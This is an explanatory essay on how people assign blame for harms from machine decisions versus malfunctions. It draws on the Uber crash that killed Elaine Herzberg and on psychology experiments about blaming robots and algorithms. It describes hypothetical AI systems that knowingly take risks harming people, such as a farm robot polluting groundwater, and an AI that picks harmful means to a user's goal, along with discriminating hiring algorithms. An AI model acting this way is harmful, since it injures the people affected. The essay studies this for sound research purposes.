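# Why harms from machine decisions are judged differently from harms from machine malfunctions

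## What counts as a machine's decision and what counts as a malfunction

An automated system can hurt a person in two broad ways. It can malfunction, which means that a part or program fails to do what its makers built it to do and so causes harm. It can also make a harmful decision, which means that it works as built and selects the harmful action from several it could have taken. The difference affects whom people blame when they hear about the injury and how angry they become. Psychologists test these reactions in experiments, philosophers argue over whether a machine can choose anything at all, and courts sort the same injuries into kinds of product defect. The problem of telling decisions from malfunctions seldom arises with a power drill, which has no options to select among, but it arises constantly with autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves for all or part of a journey.

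### One death, four causes

Suppose an autonomous vehicle kills a pedestrian. Its brakes may have failed, or a sensor may have misread the person as a drifting plastic bag. A rule that engineers wrote may have steered the car toward the pedestrian to avoid endangering its passengers. Or a system that learned to drive from examples may have selected that path for reasons nobody wrote down.

The failed brakes are a malfunction by any definition, and the written rule is a very clear example of a machine decision. Carmakers have discussed such rules in public. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) quotes a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, on whom to protect when only one life is certain to be saved: "Save the one in the car." A car that followed this policy and killed someone on the pavement would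 have worked as designed.

The misread sensor is harder to classify. A cracked lens would be a malfunction, but often the camera delivers a good image and the program attaches the wrong label to it while executing every instruction correctly. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, divide malfunctions into dysfunction, where an artefact does not or cannot do its job, and misfunction, where it may do its job but also has unintended bad effects. They argue that software cannot dysfunction. When a program fails at its purpose, the error is in the design, and the program is correctly carrying out a design that nobody intended. On this view, the misreading is the engineers' mistake and the machine has not failed. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that modern software is too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably,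 and that so many parties help make and run it that it can perform badly without either a hardware failure or a design error. A summary of their paper on the website Understanding Software (2025) adds that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer.

To compare people's reactions, we have to take "what its makers built it to do" to mean the program's purpose, not its code. Otherwise almost no program could malfunction, and there would be little to compare. If we go by purpose, the misreading is a malfunction. But it also results partly from a choice, because makers who release a program knowing that it mislabels a certain share of pedestrians have accepted those errors.

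With the trained system, even knowing its purpose does little to separate a decision from a malfunction. Its developers supply a goal and many examples, and training determines the rest. If the car heads for the pedestrian, the system may have done exactly what its training rewarded, which would make the death the result of a decision. It may also have failed to learn the behaviour its developers wanted, which would make the death the result of a malfunction. Because there is no written rule to compare the act with, two well-informed people could disagree about which happened.

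### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Real crashes mix these causes. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk (KPBS, 2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and moving at 44 mph. The software tracked her until the collision but kept changing how it classified her.

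| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
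| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

The case for a malfunction is strongest in the middle column. Uber had built the software to identify pedestrians, and it never identified this one. But the wrong labels caused harm through a feature that worked as designed. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of separate objects, most of them apparently at rest or travelling along a lane. The designers had also made no provision for jaywalkers, so the software did not assign the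 goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers chose this, or at least overlooked it, and they had reason to know better. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting people who crossed mid-block, and its own training prepared operators for them.

At 1.5 seconds the software generated a plan to steer around the object to the right. If a working system chose one of several paths at any point as events unfolded, it did so here. Three tenths of a second later the object's label changed again, and the plan was no longer possible.

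Written rules determined what the car did next. Uber had defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, another rule allowed the software to brake as hard as its limits permitted only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would merely soften it. Braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

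By the definition above, withholding the brakes was a machine decision, since the system worked as built and could have braked. But Uber chose the rule, and it also chose to switch off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars shared frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

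The car also had an operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two operators to one.

### From cause to blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These are findings about causes, and the agency says it "does not assign fault or blame."

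Blame is a judgment that someone or something is at fault for a harm, and one can admit having caused a harm without accepting blame for it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, discusses a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Tesla promised better sensors, which Nyholm reads as a partial admission that its product had helped cause the death, but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible." Google, however, had accepted some of the responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus three months earlier.

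Blame differs from cause largely because it depends on the agent's state of mind. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treats causality, blameworthiness and intention as three separate ingredients of moral responsibility. Under Halpern's definition, an agent's degree of blameworthiness depends on the probabilities the agent assigned to the different ways the world might work, and on how much the agent valued each outcome. In the Uber case, the engineers' blame therefore depends on how likely they thought a jaywalker was and how they weighed that danger against a false alarm.

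*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the path model of blame, the most detailed account of how ordinary observers judge events, which they do without using probabilities. An observer first notices that an event has violated a norm, then looks for an agent who caused it. If there is no agent, the observer may feel angry, sad or worried, but has nobody to blame. If there is one, the observer judges whether the agent brought the event about intentionally. If the event was intentional, the observer weighs the agent's reasons, and blame ranges from minimal, if the reasons justify the act, to maximal, if they do not. If the event was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so, including the capacity to foresee it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) had earlier called this a step model, because each judgment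 builds on the one before it.

When a car's brakes fail, observers treat the harm as unintentional. A brake line is not an agent, so they ask whether a mechanic or manufacturer should have caught the fault and could have. When a car follows a written rule that puts passengers first, observers treat the harm as intentional if they think the people who wrote the rule intended what the car did. They then ask what reasons those people had. Malle and colleagues cite many studies in which people blamed intentional violations more severely than unintentional ones, but in their model a well-justified decision can attract less blame than careless maintenance.

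Which branch an observer takes also depends on how they describe the event, even when the code is the same. Uber's engineers intended the software to hold back the brakes, but they did not intend anyone to die. A person who thinks of the event as "they stopped the car from braking" will judge whether the fear of false alarms was a good reason. Someone who thinks of it as "the car ran her over" will treat the death as unintended and ask what Uber should have foreseen.

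An observer judging a death caused by a trained system cannot settle whether it was intentional, because the answer depends on who counts as the agent. If the developers are the agents, the death was unintentional and blame depends on what they could have prevented. If the system is the agent, it may have acted intentionally, but nobody can give its reasons, which makes an accusation hard to support. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the model, describes how communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect critics to meet them.

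Whether people treat a machine as an agent depends on how much of a mind they see in it. Psychologists distinguish perceived agency, which is how far people think a thing can plan, choose and control what it does, from perceived experience, which is how far they think it can feel. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, measured agency with questions about planning and self-control, and experience with questions about pain and pleasure. Agency has the more obvious place in the path model, since Malle and colleagues hold that an agent is open to moral blame only if it can understand norms, remember them and intentionally adjust its behaviour to them. Experience matters more for what comes after blame, because punishing a thing that cannot suffer seems pointless.

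The evidence for the model is decent, though there is less of it for machines than for people. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, and checked whether the jurors' own answers about cause, duty and capacity predicted the division. Where the model ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Where the model ranked two parties equally, their shares came within ten percentage points only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. The model therefore predicted the order of the shares well but their sizes poorly. The test covered only unintentional harms and ranked only people and companies, not the AI. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) did apply the model to a machine. People in that study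 judged AI and human advisers on bail to be similarly causal, and the study offers this as an explanation of why they also blamed them to a similar degree.

The order of the steps is also open to dispute. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of cause and blame may influence each other over several rounds. If so, someone who already resents the idea of a car choosing its victim may come to see the car as more of a cause than someone who thinks it broke would.

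### Whether people judge the two differently, and whether they should

All of this evidence concerns how people assign blame, and it does not settle whether they assign it well. Suppose people are angrier about a death caused by a machine's decision than about the same death caused by a failed part. They might be making a mistake, since the victim has lost just as much either way, or they might be responding to a real difference. A worn brake line endangers only the people who encounter that one car, whereas the rule that held back the brakes in Tempe was running in every Volvo in Uber's test fleet. A rule also shows what the people who wrote it were prepared to trade away. Neither point is decisive, because a badly designed brake can also be fitted across a whole fleet, and the decision to fit it may reveal just as much.

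Nyholm addresses this second question, which is what kinds of agency it makes sense to attribute to a machine, regardless of what people perceive in it. A simple robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket already has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. Responsible agency also requires the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them in response. Nyholm argues that automated cars act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, and that the search for someone responsible should begin with those people. Someone could accept this account and still feel, when reading about a crash, that the car chose what to do.

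Herzberg's death cannot show how people judge a machine's decision compared with a malfunction, because a misreading, several written rules and an inattentive driver were all involved. To find out, a researcher has to keep the death the same and change only whether the machine malfunctioned or made a decision.

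## The view that people blame a machine because they see it as choosing

People may blame a machine for a harmful decision but not for a malfunction because they see the decision as a choice. Suppose a driver with no history of seizures has one at the wheel and hits a pedestrian. Most people would pity him. If he had swerved into the pedestrian to save his own car, they would blame him, because he could have done something else. According to this explanation, people see a car whose brakes fail as being like the driver who had the seizure, and a car that selects a path through a pedestrian as being like the driver who swerved.

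It may make sense to say that a program could have done otherwise, even if the same inputs will often make it do the same thing again. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should not expect free will to require indeterministic algorithms. He asks instead whether we can explain what the system does without treating it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternative possibilities. Ordinary observers may think in a similar way. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, point out that agency includes being able to foresee consequences and to act differently in the same situation. Anyone who sees agency in a robot will therefore think that it could have avoided the harm. Bigman, Waytz and colleagues (2019), in *Holding Robots Responsible*, predicted that judgments of a robot's responsibility would depend on how far people saw it as aware of its situation,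 acting intentionally and having free will.

People can easily see agency in a machine even if it has none. Few people know how a robot works, so they explain its behaviour in terms of human thinking, which they know better. This tendency is stronger when the behaviour is surprising, and Dawtry and Callan suggest that harm may have an especially strong effect because it is unexpected. Dawtry and Callan concede that blaming an unfeeling machine seems pointless, but the explanation is about what people do, so it could be correct even if people are making a mistake.

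This explanation works only if signs of autonomy lead people to see more agency in a machine, seeing more agency leads them to blame it more, and they see less agency behind a harm when the machine has malfunctioned. Researchers have tested the first two claims much more thoroughly than the third.

### Identical accidents with different labels

Dawtry and Callan tested whether a label alone can make people blame a machine. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in settings such as healthcare, manufacturing and the military, each in two versions that differed only in calling the equipment an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one account, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a metal rod that the robot (or machine) is moving impales his shoulder. In Study 1, 145 people each read eight accounts, four with each label. On seven-point scales, they rated the equipment's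 agency, its blame, and the blame of a human manager directly responsible for employees' safety.

The robot label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29 points. Blame of the manager hardly changed (0.03 points, well within chance). An estimated 0.15 points of the extra blame, or about half, came through perceived agency. This estimate multiplies the 0.27-point rise in agency by the 0.57 points of blame that went with each further point of agency. The other half of the extra blame was small enough to be chance.

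This effect is small, since the label moved blame by only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, about a twentieth of the range. One of the three questions in the blame score asked whether the robot or machine had caused the accident, so some of the 0.29 may reflect judgments of cause rather than fault.

Study 2 repeated the test with 143 people and added questions about experience. The label raised ratings of agency by 0.30 points and blame by 0.35, and the higher agency ratings again accounted for part of the extra blame. Ratings of experience were near the bottom of the scale for both robots and machines, so the extra blame did not come from a belief that the robots could feel. Dawtry and Callan acknowledge that experience might matter for a machine that seemed able to feel.

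In both studies, people might have blamed the robot first and credited it with agency afterwards. Dawtry and Callan thought this unlikely and did not test it. In Study 3, however, they directly varied how much agency the robot appeared to have. They described an armed humanoid robot to 282 people, giving it either more or less sophisticated sensors, recognition, navigation and independence from human oversight. Everyone then read about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer orders a technical operator to deploy the robot, which fires its machine gun in circumstances that are "not fully clear". The team finds two dead men and an injured civilian girl, who later dies.

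| Party blamed for the girl's death (1 to 7) | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The more sophisticated robot received more blame, and this time the score left out the question about cause. But its average was still below the midpoint of the scale and well below the blame for either human, and neither human was blamed less when the robot was more sophisticated. People may also have blamed the better robot more because they thought it should have avoided a mistake, without thinking that it chose to shoot the girl. Better sensors could have made it easier for the robot to recognise her as a girl, and in the path model of blame, a greater capacity to prevent an unintentional harm brings more blame for failing to prevent it.

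None of the three studies varied the cause of the accident. Participants who read about the car plant were not told whether a sensor failed or the program detected the worker and kept the rod moving. Dawtry and Callan left this out deliberately, because observers of a real accident seldom know what part a robot's choices played. They add that most real injuries involving robots come from unsafe working practices, human error or mechanical faults. Their results show that people blame a machine slightly more when they think of it as autonomous, even if nobody has told them that it chose anything. The studies did not test whether the extra blame would disappear if people heard that a part had broken.

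In an experiment by van der Woerdt and Haselager, as summarised in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), people blamed a robot more, and saw more agency in it, when it seemed to fail at a task for lack of effort than when it seemed to lack the ability. This fits the view that people blame a machine because they see it as choosing, since only the robot that did not try could have done better. However, being unable to do a task is not quite the same as breaking down, and being lazy is not the same as choosing a harmful act.

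### A robot that knows the risk

Stuart and Kneer wrote a story in which the choice is explicit. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracted company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves the fertiliser undiluted and many people fall seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes it and nobody does. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions.

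If Jarvis knew about the pollution and used the fertiliser anyway, Jarvis was reckless, which in law means knowingly taking a substantial risk. Participants were as willing to attribute this knowledge to the robot as to the human or the company, and they judged the act equally wrong for all three. Knowledge raised blame for all three and had by far the largest effect on it. The robot usually received somewhat less blame than the other two, but its average was still above the midpoint of the scale when it knew the risk. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a similar pattern for a robot pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. People judged the robot's action about as wrong as a human pilot's. Their overall rating of its moral responsibility was above the midpoint, but they held the human considerably more responsible.

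Another of Stuart and Kneer's findings fits the explanation poorly. People blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented any illness. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want a human to answer for what happened and so play down the robot's guilt. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew the risk and not significant when it did not, so it may not be real. If it is, perceived agency affects blame least when somebody has been hurt.

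Telling readers that a robot "can make its own decisions" also suggests much of the agency that they then attribute to it. A second experiment in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) varied the description of the robot's abilities. Each of the 347 participants read about one of three versions of the robot, Jarvis. The simplest had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The middle version also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions, having learned to associate "distress" with a low battery or an overheating motor. In every version, Jarvis was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater and used it anyway.

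People judged the simplest robot much less reckless than the other two and blamed it substantially less. The middle and most advanced robots did not differ significantly on either measure, so the emotions had no detectable effect. Yet people judged the act about equally wrong for all three robots.

This supports the explanation but also narrows it. All three robots took the same known risk, and people blamed each according to how much it seemed to understand. Choosing one option among several is therefore not enough to draw much blame, and people also seem to look for an understanding of what the machine is doing to someone. By that standard, many real machine decisions would look more like those of the simplest Jarvis. Uber's software never treated pedestrians away from a crosswalk as trying to cross, so it had little understanding of what Elaine Herzberg was doing, and a written rule about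 braking has none.

Kneer and Stuart also conclude that a more sophisticated robot takes some of the blame off the company that uses it. People judged Shill & Co. less reckless, and its conduct less wrong, when its robot was more sophisticated. But the effect on the company's blame narrowly missed statistical significance, and Dawtry and Callan found no such reduction in blame for their manager, officer or operator. The company's own conduct could also explain the judgements about Shill & Co., because it is careless to use a robot with no concept of pollution to spread fertiliser.

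### Agency, experience and the weight of intention

The most advanced Jarvis had emotions as well as every ability of the middle version, so the experiment could not show how people would judge a robot that felt things but could not plan. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) varied agency and experience separately in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. They collected 625 valid responses from people in the UK, who each read about a character named Alice. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, each described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's actions were in nine scenarios. In one, Alice is delivering groceries and swerves to avoid a falling tree, seriously injuring a pedestrian. In another, she consistently gives female employees smaller raises.

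Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how people arrive at a judgment of wrongness. Leaving out the constant and the error term, their basic equation is

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

where W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention. The last term allows harm to count for more when the act seems intentional. If b₁ is large, people judge mainly by the outcome, and if b₂ is large, they judge mainly by the intention. The equations they fitted for the human and for the machines imply the following weights.

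| Alice | Weight of harm, at median intention | Weight of intention, at median harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Machine with low agency | 0.38 | 0.22 |

High agency closed most of the gap between machines and humans in how much weight people gave to harm, and about half the gap in how much weight they gave to intention. Experience had no effect that held up in both of the statistical models Zhang and colleagues tried. They conclude that agency makes judgments of machines more like judgments of people and that experience does not.

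If people give little weight to a machine's intention, it should matter little to them whether the machine chose the harm or malfunctioned. The more agency they see in the machine, the more this difference should matter to them.

However, the figures for intention depend on how the researchers simplified their equations. They kept only the coefficients that were significant in both models, so they dropped one that suggested agency lowers the weight of intention. If we put back every coefficient from the model they used for their equations, the weight of intention at median harm is about 0.25 for low-experience machines, whether their agency is high or low. The weight of harm still falls, from 0.39 at low agency to 0.29 at high agency. The evidence is therefore fairly solid that people care less about outcomes when a machine seems agentic, but weak that they care more about its intentions,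 and the explanation relies more on intentions.

Zhang and colleagues also measured judgments of wrongness rather than blame. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, the robot's abilities affected how much people blamed it but not their judgments of wrongness, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

A broader survey suggests that perceived experience may matter too. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people in the United States to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. They measured what they call moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Among the AI systems, perceived experience predicted moral agency about as well as perceived agency did. Perceived agency predicted moral agency less strongly for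 the AI systems than for the other things.

One reason may be that machines differ in how much harm they can do. People saw the most agency in Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, but relatively little moral agency. They gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving car the highest moral agency of any AI system, at about the level of a chimpanzee. Unlike Cicero, the car can kill someone, and Bigman and colleagues had expected the capacity for harm to matter, among other factors. These ratings show only correlations, though, and none of the participants was judging an actual accident.

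It is also hard to change how much agency people see in a machine without changing how much feeling they see in it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than calling it autonomous raised its perceived sentience. They did not measure blame, but an experiment that describes a machine as having feelings may also make people see it as more able to choose.

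If people blame a machine because they see it as choosing, they should blame it less when it seems unable to choose. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something like this using stories about bank lending in which a team of two makes a harmful mistake and nobody knows which member was at fault. People held a human member more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which helped to explain the difference, but a general measure of how much mind they saw in it did not.

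### Whether people mean what they say

The results so far come from people responding to stories, and a story's wording may lead people to see the agency that researchers then measure. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on this. When the researchers described the act in mental terms, people held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but their ratings of how intentionally it had acted did not differ. For a human, both ratings were higher when the consequences were bad. The difference in the robot's responsibility is therefore hard to explain by how far people saw it as choosing.

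When the researchers removed the mental language and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and people attributed more intention and praise to both robots and humans for good consequences than for bad ones. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations unless a story mentions a guilty state of mind. Because the study changed both the question and the descriptions, we cannot tell how much each change contributed to the reversal. The result is still a reason for caution about Jarvis, because about half of the participants who judged the robot in Stuart and Kneer's experiment had read that it knew about the pollution before they rated whether it knew.

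A more basic objection is that people who attribute knowledge to a robot are speaking loosely. A driver may say that a car "wants" to change lanes when its indicator flashes, without believing that the car wants anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, a much easier method than working through its design. If people are only doing this when they call a robot reckless, they may not believe that it chose anything, and their blame may be a figure of speech too.

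Stuart and Kneer designed part of their experiment to test whether people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. After the main questions, participants saw the story again and rated how far they agreed with each of four statements shown on one screen. The statements were that Jarvis knew the groundwater would suffer, that Jarvis "knew" it (in scare quotes), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If participants had been speaking loosely, they should have agreed less that the robot knew and more that it "knew" or merely had information. They did not, and the pattern of agreement across the four statements was no different for the robot than for the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to the robot.

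The test is ingenious, but it does not settle the question. Participants rated each statement separately, and anyone who knows something also has information about it, so they could agree with all four statements whether or not they were speaking literally. Some may not have noticed the scare quotes or understood their purpose. A forced choice between "knew" and "had information" would have shown more clearly what participants meant.

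People's explanations of their judgments also give evidence of what they have in mind. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI picked harmful means to a user's harmless goal. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, and a fifth of them mentioned the AI's autonomy when they explained their ratings.

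## The view that people judge machines by the harm and not by the intention

Since only a fifth of those participants mentioned the AI's autonomy, perhaps most people pay little attention to whether a machine chose anything and look mainly at the damage it did. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) collected judgments of more than 80 scenarios from 5,904 people in the United States and concluded that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

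If this view is right, people will still judge the driver who swerved far more harshly than the one who had a seizure. But they will judge the car with failed brakes and the car that selected its path about equally harshly, because the pedestrian is hurt just as badly in both cases.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

Each scenario was a short story in two versions, identical except that a person acted in one and a machine in the other. Hidalgo and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read about either people or machines. Each participant read seven or eight stories, and about 150 to 200 people judged each version. In most of the stories, participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was. The experiments did not vary whether a machine malfunctioned or made a decision, so only the ratings of intention are evidence about that difference.

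In one of the accidents, a supermarket's driver, or its driverless car, swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control and seriously injures a pedestrian on the pavement. People rated the car's action as more harmful and less moral than the driver's, and they were more likely to say they would have done what the driver did than what the car did. They even saw slightly more intention in the car. Hidalgo and colleagues put the ratings on scales from 0 to 1, and average intention in the car accidents was below 0.3. A wrongness of 0.5 means neither right nor wrong. In the group of accidents that includes this one, average wrongness was below 0.5 for the human and above it for the machine.

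Other stories describe behaviour that looks deliberate. In one, an audit finds that the new manager or algorithm screening a company's job candidates never selects Hispanic candidates, even when they are as well qualified as the others. Other versions concern African American or Asian candidates. People saw more intention in the manager than in the algorithm and held the manager more responsible. Wrongness was above 0.75 in this group of stories, and people tended to judge the humans slightly more harshly than the machines. In the City Journal interview *man judging machine*, Hidalgo said that people judge biased humans and biased machines "quite similarly".

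Hidalgo and colleagues explain the reversal by how people attribute intention. People tend to see a person's action as either fully intended or not intended at all, so they excuse the driver and condemn the manager. They attribute a moderate amount of intention to a machine in both cases, so they neither fully excuse it nor fully blame it.

### How much intention counts

To summarise these patterns, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted the equation that Zhang and colleagues later used, which predicts wrongness (W) from harm (H), intention (I) and the product of the two. They used more than 27,000 individual responses. Leaving out the constants and error terms, the basic estimates are:

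People: W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

Machines: W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI

In judgments of people, the largest coefficient is on the product of harm and intention, so harm counts for much more when the person meant to do it. In judgments of machines, the largest coefficient is on harm alone. The coefficients on intention are negative because people think better of a harmless act if it was intentional, and some of the stories describe good deeds, such as correcting an unfair hiring process.

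The coefficients imply the following changes in wrongness.

| Change in the story | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm goes from none to extreme in a wholly unintentional act | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Harm goes from none to extreme in a wholly intentional act | +0.70 | +0.65 |
| Intention goes from none to extreme in an extremely harmful act | +0.35 | +0.14 |

When an accident causes harm, the harm adds about twice as much to how wrong people judge the act to be if a machine did it than if a person did. Intention adds less than half as much for a machine as for a person. If this view is right, we would expect people to forgive machines less than humans for accidents but more for acts that look deliberate, and to care less about whether a machine malfunctioned or decided.

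The effect could be smaller still, because people see a narrower range of intention in machines. For illustration, suppose harm is 0.8 and people rate a driver's intention at 0.1 for a seizure and 0.9 for a deliberate swerve, and a car's intention at 0.2 for failed brakes and 0.5 for a path it selected. By the equations, the deliberate swerve is then about 0.20 worse than the seizure, but the selected path is only about 0.02 worse than the failed brakes.

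However, the estimates do not support the strongest version of the claim. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo wrote that intent is "irrelevant" to how people judge machines. The machine coefficient on harm multiplied by intention (0.303) is almost as large as the one on harm alone (0.345). Harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in wrongness for humans as well as machines, while intention alone explained at most 2% for either. The 2% figure understates the role of intention, because intention makes good acts look better and bad acts look worse, and these effects partly cancel out. Still, the results show that the difference between judging people and judging machines is one of degree.

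The model also treats harm and intention as facts about the story, but both are ratings by the same people who rated how wrong it was. Someone who dislikes the idea of a driverless car may rate a story about one as more harmful, more intentional and more wrong. Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their approach a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people using it would consider untrue.

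Cases of physical harm are a further difficulty for this view. In one of the most serious stories, a human or AI police officer goes ahead with an ambush of a drug cartel in a place full of innocent people, and several civilians are killed or injured. People judged the AI's action to be worse, although the model predicts harsher judgments of humans when harm and intention are both very high. Hidalgo and colleagues class the story as accidental manslaughter, which would fit the model better, but the decision to go ahead was deliberate. They also report that people were generally harsher on machines in stories about physical harm and harsher on humans in stories about unfairness. Differences in perceived intention explained most of the second pattern but not the first.

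Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, found a similar harshness toward machines in road-accident dilemmas, where the driver or the car has to choose whom to endanger. People thought better of an action the more lives it spared, whether a human or a machine took it, but they considered the same action more justifiable when a human driver took it. The evidence that people forgive machines for acts that look deliberate comes mostly from cases such as biased hiring, so it would be unwise to expect the same leniency when a car chooses a path that hits a pedestrian.

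### Discrimination without a prejudiced motive

The most detailed work on why people might be lenient also concerns hiring. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, argue that people are less outraged by a biased algorithm because they do not think it is prejudiced. In one of their eight studies, 770 people read about a technology company that hires almost no women because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm gives women's applications lower scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 73 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations, between small and medium by the usual conventions.

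People also saw less prejudice in the algorithm (59) than in the specialist (75), and in a statistical model this gap accounted for the whole difference in outrage. Five further experiments, covering race and age as well as gender, found differences in outrage of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the typical effect may be fairly modest.

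Ignorance of how algorithms work does not seem to explain the weaker outrage. Bigman and colleagues repeated the test with 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies and again found less outrage at the algorithm. The gap was largest among those who said they knew the most about AI and undetectable among those who said they knew the least.

This leniency helped the company only slightly. In another study, participants rated their outrage at the company twice, first after learning who screened the applications and again after learning of the discrimination. Outrage rose by 49 points when a specialist had discriminated and by 41 when an algorithm had. But participants had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and their final outrage (60 for the specialist and 65 for the algorithm) did not differ significantly. When people compared two discriminating companies side by side, they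 judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less negatively.

In the eighth study, people were less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. American courts do not necessarily share this view. Hidalgo and colleagues point out that in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that discriminatory outcomes could violate employment law whatever the employer intended.

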